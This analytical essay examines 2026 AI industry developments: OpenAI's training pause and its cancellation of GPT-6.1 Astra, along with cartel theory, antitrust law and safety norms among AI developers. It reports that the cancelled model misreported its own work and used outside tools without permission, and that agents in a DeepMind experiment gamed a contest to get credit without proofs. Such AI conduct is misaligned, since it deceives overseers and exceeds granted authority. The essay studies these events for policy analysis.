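On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the work it monitored.

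Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Anthropic had held models back too, and for a few weeks the whole frontier seemed to be moving more slowly. Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) listed other possible explanations for the slowdown. Developers might have been short of compute, cutting spending before going public, or trying to keep challengers out.

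OpenAI's account of what it stopped fits a security problem better than a shortage of compute. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI first paused runs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then checked each type of work before restarting it. But this is OpenAI's own account. A few quiet weeks are also weak evidence about the industry, because models do not come out at regular intervals, and the lull was short. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) reports that in September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and then two more models, Sol and Luna.

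On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was not always honest about what it had done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. But it was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up an improvement in capability by cancelling the release.

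The cancellation is evidence against the simplest prediction of the 2013 model, that a developer with a close rival will take almost no precautions. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI with taking its duty to limit harm seriously. But an AI model that misreports its own work is also a bad product. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a repeated race in which a team caught developing unsafely loses its customers, which gives it a selfish reason to be careful. The cancellation does not show how OpenAI would treat an AI model that served customers well but endangered everyone else.

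OpenAI also lost little ground by holding back. It had just launched three models, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra was level with Anthropic's best. The two-week pause in August probably had little effect too. Anthropic's best models gained about two points a month on Epoch AI's capabilities index during 2026, so even a complete two-week stop would set a developer at that pace back by about one point. Keeping the largest training run on hold for longer may have caused a bigger setback.

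Cancelling a release also may not slow the race to build more capable models. A developer can still use what it has learned, or the unreleased model itself, to build the next one, and OpenAI expected its next models to be more capable. The August pause was a stronger restraint because it stopped some of the training.

In Gan's model, even much greater restraint by one developer would leave most of the danger in place. If one of three developers cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its compute, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three make the same cut. A developer pausing for months while a close rival pulled ahead would better test whether competition still allows caution, but OpenAI did nothing close to that in 2026.

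## Whether developers can agree on safety norms and keep them

A safety norm is a rule about safety that several developers follow by agreement, custom or law. In Gan's model, a norm that every developer follows reduces the danger far more than one developer slowing down alone. But once the others are following it, each developer could win customers by quietly going faster. Members of a cartel face the same temptation, because after they agree to keep prices high, each can gain by cutting its own. Cartel theory is therefore a good starting point for asking whether developers could keep a safety norm.

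### When an agreement enforces itself

Suppose n equal firms share a profit of Π per period as long as all of them keep an agreement, so each earns Π/n. A firm that breaks it takes the whole of Π for one period, after which competition cuts everyone's profit to zero. Let δ be the weight a firm puts on the future, so that a dollar next period is worth δ dollars today. Keeping the agreement is then worth

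Π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = Π / [n(1 − δ)]

and breaking it is worth Π. Keeping it pays if δ is at least 1 − 1/n. Each extra firm makes the agreement harder to keep, because it reduces every member's share but not what a member could gain by cheating.

A period here is the time the others take to notice a breach and respond, so slow detection lowers δ. The last column of the table shows how quickly the others would have to respond, assuming an interest rate of 10% a year and a 30% chance each year that the market changes so much that the agreement stops mattering.

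| Number of firms | Lowest weight on the future | Slowest response that still deters cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 18 months |
| 3 | 0.67 | 11 months |
| 6 | 0.83 | 5 months |
| 8 | 0.88 | 3.5 months |
| 30 | 0.97 | 4 weeks |

Eight developers that respond to a violation within three months could keep an agreement that would fail among three developers that take a year to respond. Better detection can therefore make up for having more developers.

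Unlike the members of a price cartel, developers share a danger that gives them a reason to keep a safety norm, and the condition leaves this out. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this danger can lead two rivals to hold back without a contract. But the condition also assumes that the other developers can take away a cheater's profits, which may not be true of AI.

### Why retaliation might fail

A developer that breaks the agreement might get far enough ahead to keep a fraction k of the industry's profit permanently, whatever its rivals do. The lowest weight on the future that can sustain the agreement then rises to (1 − 1/n)/(1 − k). With two developers and a k of 25%, it rises from 0.50 to 0.67. Once k reaches 1/n, no weight is high enough, because the cheating developer gets a windfall and still earns at least its old share permanently. For example, eight developers could not deter a member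 that expected to keep an eighth of the industry's profit.

If a lead in automated research compounds, developers have more reason to break an agreement on safety norms to get ahead. The evidence does not yet show whether such leads compound, so developers may disagree about it. The agreement would then last only if the developer most confident that leads compound still had enough doubt to keep to it.

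Retaliation is also more dangerous among AI developers than in an ordinary cartel. Oil producers punish a cheater by pumping more oil, which costs them money. AI developers would punish one by racing, which could kill them along with everyone else, so the threat is harder to believe. A safer punishment would cut off something the cheater needs, such as new chips or the right to sell in the United States, but that requires help from a supplier or a government.

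A slowdown also helps firms that never joined the agreement, much as a cartel's high prices attract newcomers. If the members halve their pace, an outsider that starts four months behind would catch up in eight months if it kept its old pace. It would probably take somewhat longer, because the members would release fewer new models for it to copy. Cheap research labour is likely to increase the number of outsiders. The members could invite them in, but expanding the agreement from three developers to eight would raise the minimum weight each must place on the future for the agreement to hold from 0.67 to 0.88.

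### What is visible from outside a developer

The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that a cartel's main difficulty is detecting secret price cuts. Research is even easier to hide than a discount, because at least one customer knows about the discount. Anyone can test a public model, and satellite images allow a rough estimate of a data centre's compute. But neither shows what a developer's internal models can do, or how it divides its compute between research, safety work and customers.

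Even a developer's own staff may struggle to follow automated research. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal research platform in August. Automated monitors checked the agents' actions in advance, and humans supervised the work.

The same article describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind researchers put a hundred AI agents into a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a way to get credit without proving anything, and others copied it. Some agents reported the cheating, and one sent the organisers a proposed fix. The contest collapsed about half an hour after the first agent found the trick, and the humans read the complaints only afterwards.

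*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) discusses limiting research speed by capping the percentage of compute that a developer uses for research and development. Suppose a developer has a million chips and may use 30% of them for research. If it uses another 5% for research but labels it "product testing", it gains 50,000 research chips, a sixth more than the cap allows. Metering its electricity supply would not reveal this, so an inspector would have to look at what the chips were doing.

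METR's investigation of Anthropic shows that a developer can let inspectors in. But because of Anthropic's redactions, its rivals have to trust METR's summary. The summary may be enough for a general judgement about acceleration, but it is less likely to satisfy a company deciding whether to stop its own most valuable project.

### What developers and governments proposed in 2026

In July, Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private, industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under government oversight. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* suggests that developers at first voluntarily share frontier models with the body for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The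 body would use regularly updated benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier, and would exempt the rest. It could also coordinate a slowdown if necessary.

Demis Hassabis called for a U.S.-led global AI watchdog and hoped to have it running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The federal version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to start a private Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, as first reported in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

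Nobody has explained how the authority would enforce its standards. Fortune (2026) pointed out in July that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA, is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such a body. Without a federal agency's backing, the new authority could help developers detect a breach sooner, but it might be able to punish one with little more than bad publicity.

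The White House has its own voluntary framework for vetting models, which gives the government up to 30 days to review a frontier model before release, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework excludes open models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". By August the White House had finished the framework but planned to show the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). A developer that does not take part therefore cannot tell what its rivals have promised, which makes the framework a poor basis for trust among developers.

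In July, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Fortune (2026).

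By September, Amodei was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) publicly responded in favour. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and described steps that Anthropic is taking voluntarily. The principles, listed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), include evaluators who work inside each developer with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without people. The embedded evaluators matter more for keeping an agreement, because nobody could enforce the speed limit without them.

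Anthropic's draft bill is weaker than what Amodei had called for. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he wanted a federal agency that could immediately block a model's release. Under the confidential draft, which Politico published in October, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reported that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a passage that would override some state laws.

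The states may act first. On 18 November, California published a report, commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, that calls for independent monitors inside AI developers, emergency shutdown orders and the power to cap recursive self-improvement. Hashim and colleagues report that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to start working on it with the legislature in January. In Congress, a revised version of the FRONTIER Act now treats self-improvement as a separate category of catastrophic risk. None of these proposals was law by early December, and the existing arrangements were voluntary.

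### Why competition law gets in the way

A safety agreement strong enough to work may violate competition law. In *AI & antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) examined fourteen ways AI developers might cooperate, some possible today and others applicable only to more advanced AI. They concluded that several could infringe Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition.

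American law has a similar rule in section 1 of the Sherman Act. For most agreements between competitors, courts weigh the benefits against the harm. But they usually condemn an agreement to limit output without considering the reasons for it, and a joint pause in developing products closely resembles such an agreement.

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) assesses the legal risk of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each developer decides independently whether to stop, the legal risk is small, but they are unlikely to all stop. A formal agreement among the developers carries the greatest risk. Separate contracts with the same auditor are easier to defend in court, although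 one company's failed test still delays another's product.

Notification, inspections and penalties make a pause easier to keep, but Felstead points out that they also help prove the developers made an agreement. Developers would therefore find it hard to design a pause that is both lawful and likely to last.

Developers may not be able to defend an agreement against an antitrust claim on the grounds that it makes AI safer. An American engineers' association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, since they fall mostly on people who are not customers, but companies can hardly rely on that.

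Within a week of Amodei's September essay, four subscribers to AI services filed the first lawsuit, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. As Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint treats the essay as an offer and the other leaders' public replies as acceptance, and uses no internal documents. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver, which the plaintiffs present as evidence that the companies knew the risk.

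*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. If their position prevailed, developers could slow down only independently, which is the least effective option in the racing models. Whether or not the suit succeeds, it gives developers a reason to say less in public about what they would do if others slowed down, which makes an informal norm harder to establish.

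AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration dismissed the request, and Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls it a ruse. The antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption too. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. But many of the experts wanted official guidance, such as a letter in which the Justice Department states in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan.

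Guidance would probably be enough for shared tests and incident reports, which resemble what ordinary standards organisations do. It would protect a pause less, because it does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at certain capability thresholds, since developers would not be conspiring by obeying it. The law would also replace the threat of racing with a legal penalty.

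### Whether safety rules protect incumbents

Critics of safety rules often describe them as regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading firms shape regulation to keep others out. The charge has some basis, because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a smaller firm's revenue. If testing and auditing a model costs $20 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2% of it on compliance, while a challenger with $100 million spends 20%.

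According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied to such critics in August that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and Anthropic says it tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies. Hassabis's plan is consistent with this, because it exempts non-frontier models built by start-ups and universities. A challenger would not have to take the tests until it reached the frontier, and by then $20 million would be a small part of its costs.

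The exemption works only if the definition of "frontier" keeps being updated. AI of a given quality gets cheaper so quickly that a fixed threshold would soon cover models a start-up could afford to build. Hassabis wants regular updates, but the organisation making them would get most of its money from the industry. An incumbent that wanted to keep challengers out could argue for slower updates to the threshold without opposing the exemption itself.

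Some rules would help challengers. If a rule delays closed models by 30 days for a review but exempts open models, Moonshot's three-month lag behind the best public model could shrink to two months. The gain would be smaller if Moonshot relies on copying closed models, because the rule would also delay its access to them.

A slowdown that covers every developer could preserve the current ranking. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei called for one when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares to the public. But who would benefit depends on which developers the rule slows, not on Amodei's motives. Followers catch up if only the leaders slow down, while the leaders gain if the rule also holds back followers whose models are not yet dangerous. Tests that apply only above a certain capability are therefore less open to the charge of protecting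 incumbents than an antitrust exemption that lets the largest developers decide among themselves how fast the industry should move.

### Fewer developers, with fewer people inside them

Safety norms would be easier to keep in a market with two or three developers, but each developer would have more power. Automated research could also remove the people who limit how a company's leaders use that power. Today, dozens or hundreds of employees may know enough about a new model to notice something seriously wrong, and they can object, refuse to help, resign or go to a journalist. If agents do the work, perhaps only a few executives and research directors will know that much.

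The number of people who know about a violation could greatly affect whether anyone reports it. Suppose a developer secretly breaks a safety agreement, and each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 87%. If five know, it is 5%. The drop would be smaller if colleagues tend to share the same views, because the chance of a report from the group of 200 would then be lower.

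Companies could end up with few human researchers without anyone planning it. Human researchers are expensive and may slow down the agents, so a company that keeps them for oversight could fall behind one that does not. Small groups are also easier to bribe or threaten. A chief executive who wanted a widely used model to favour the company's political allies would today have to hide the change from many colleagues, but in an automated company might only have to give a few instructions. A government that wanted to take over the company would also need the cooperation of fewer people.

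Employees are not a very strong check even now. In November, some Anthropic employees asked whether the company should stop training better frontier models even if its competitors continued. Amodei rejected the idea, according to a *New York Times* article that Hashim and colleagues quote. But they could at least raise the question, and the public learned that they had.

Automation might strengthen oversight instead. Companies could hire more people for a while because each person would be more productive, particularly to supervise agents and set their goals. They could also assign some agents to audit the others and report misconduct. The DeepMind experiment suggests that agents may be willing to do this, but that their reports are of little use if nobody reads them in time. Embedded evaluators could replace part of the lost check if they can report to someone outside the company.

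### Which norms could work with two, six or many developers

The table applies the repeated-game condition, and what outsiders can observe, to four possible norms.

| Norm | Two developers | Six developers | Many developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | By mutual agreement | Through a standards body | Only as a legal condition of sale |
| Report serious incidents | By mutual agreement | If an independent body collects the reports | Only where governments can inspect |
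| Withhold a dangerous capability | Until an outsider develops it | For a shorter time, if all six agree | Not for long |
| Slow down internal research | With inspectors at both companies | Probably only by law, with permanent inspectors | Only by controlling the supply of chips |

Testing before release is the easiest norm to keep because a release is public. If a developer skips the tests, its rivals find out the same day, which is fast enough to deter cheating even among 30 developers if they can punish it. Slowing internal research is the hardest because a breach could stay secret for months. In the earlier example, six developers would have to respond to a breach within about five months, so occasional inspections would not be enough.

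Release tests are the easier norm, but they would do less than a limit on research to reduce the danger from automating it. A developer can comply with every release test while its internal models build their successors. Release tests could still be a useful first step, because they would help establish the inspectors, shared definitions and habit of reporting that a limit on research would need.

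An agreement among many developers is the wrong way to maintain safety norms, because some developer will always be outside it and open-weight models cannot be recalled once released. Governments would have to act where the market is still concentrated, such as the supply of chips, and prepare for the capabilities that spread anyway.

Safety norms look easiest to agree on and keep when there are only two developers, though much depends on where they are. Two American companies would answer to the same courts, and Congress could require both to admit inspectors. If one were American and the other Chinese, no court could punish either for cheating the other. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* notes that China has called for a global AI organisation open to all countries, and says foreign companies would probably submit to an American-led one only for access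 to the American market. A Chinese developer that sells mainly at home could do without that access. An agreement between the two countries would therefore need inspectors both governments trust, and each government would have to believe it could catch up if the other cheated.
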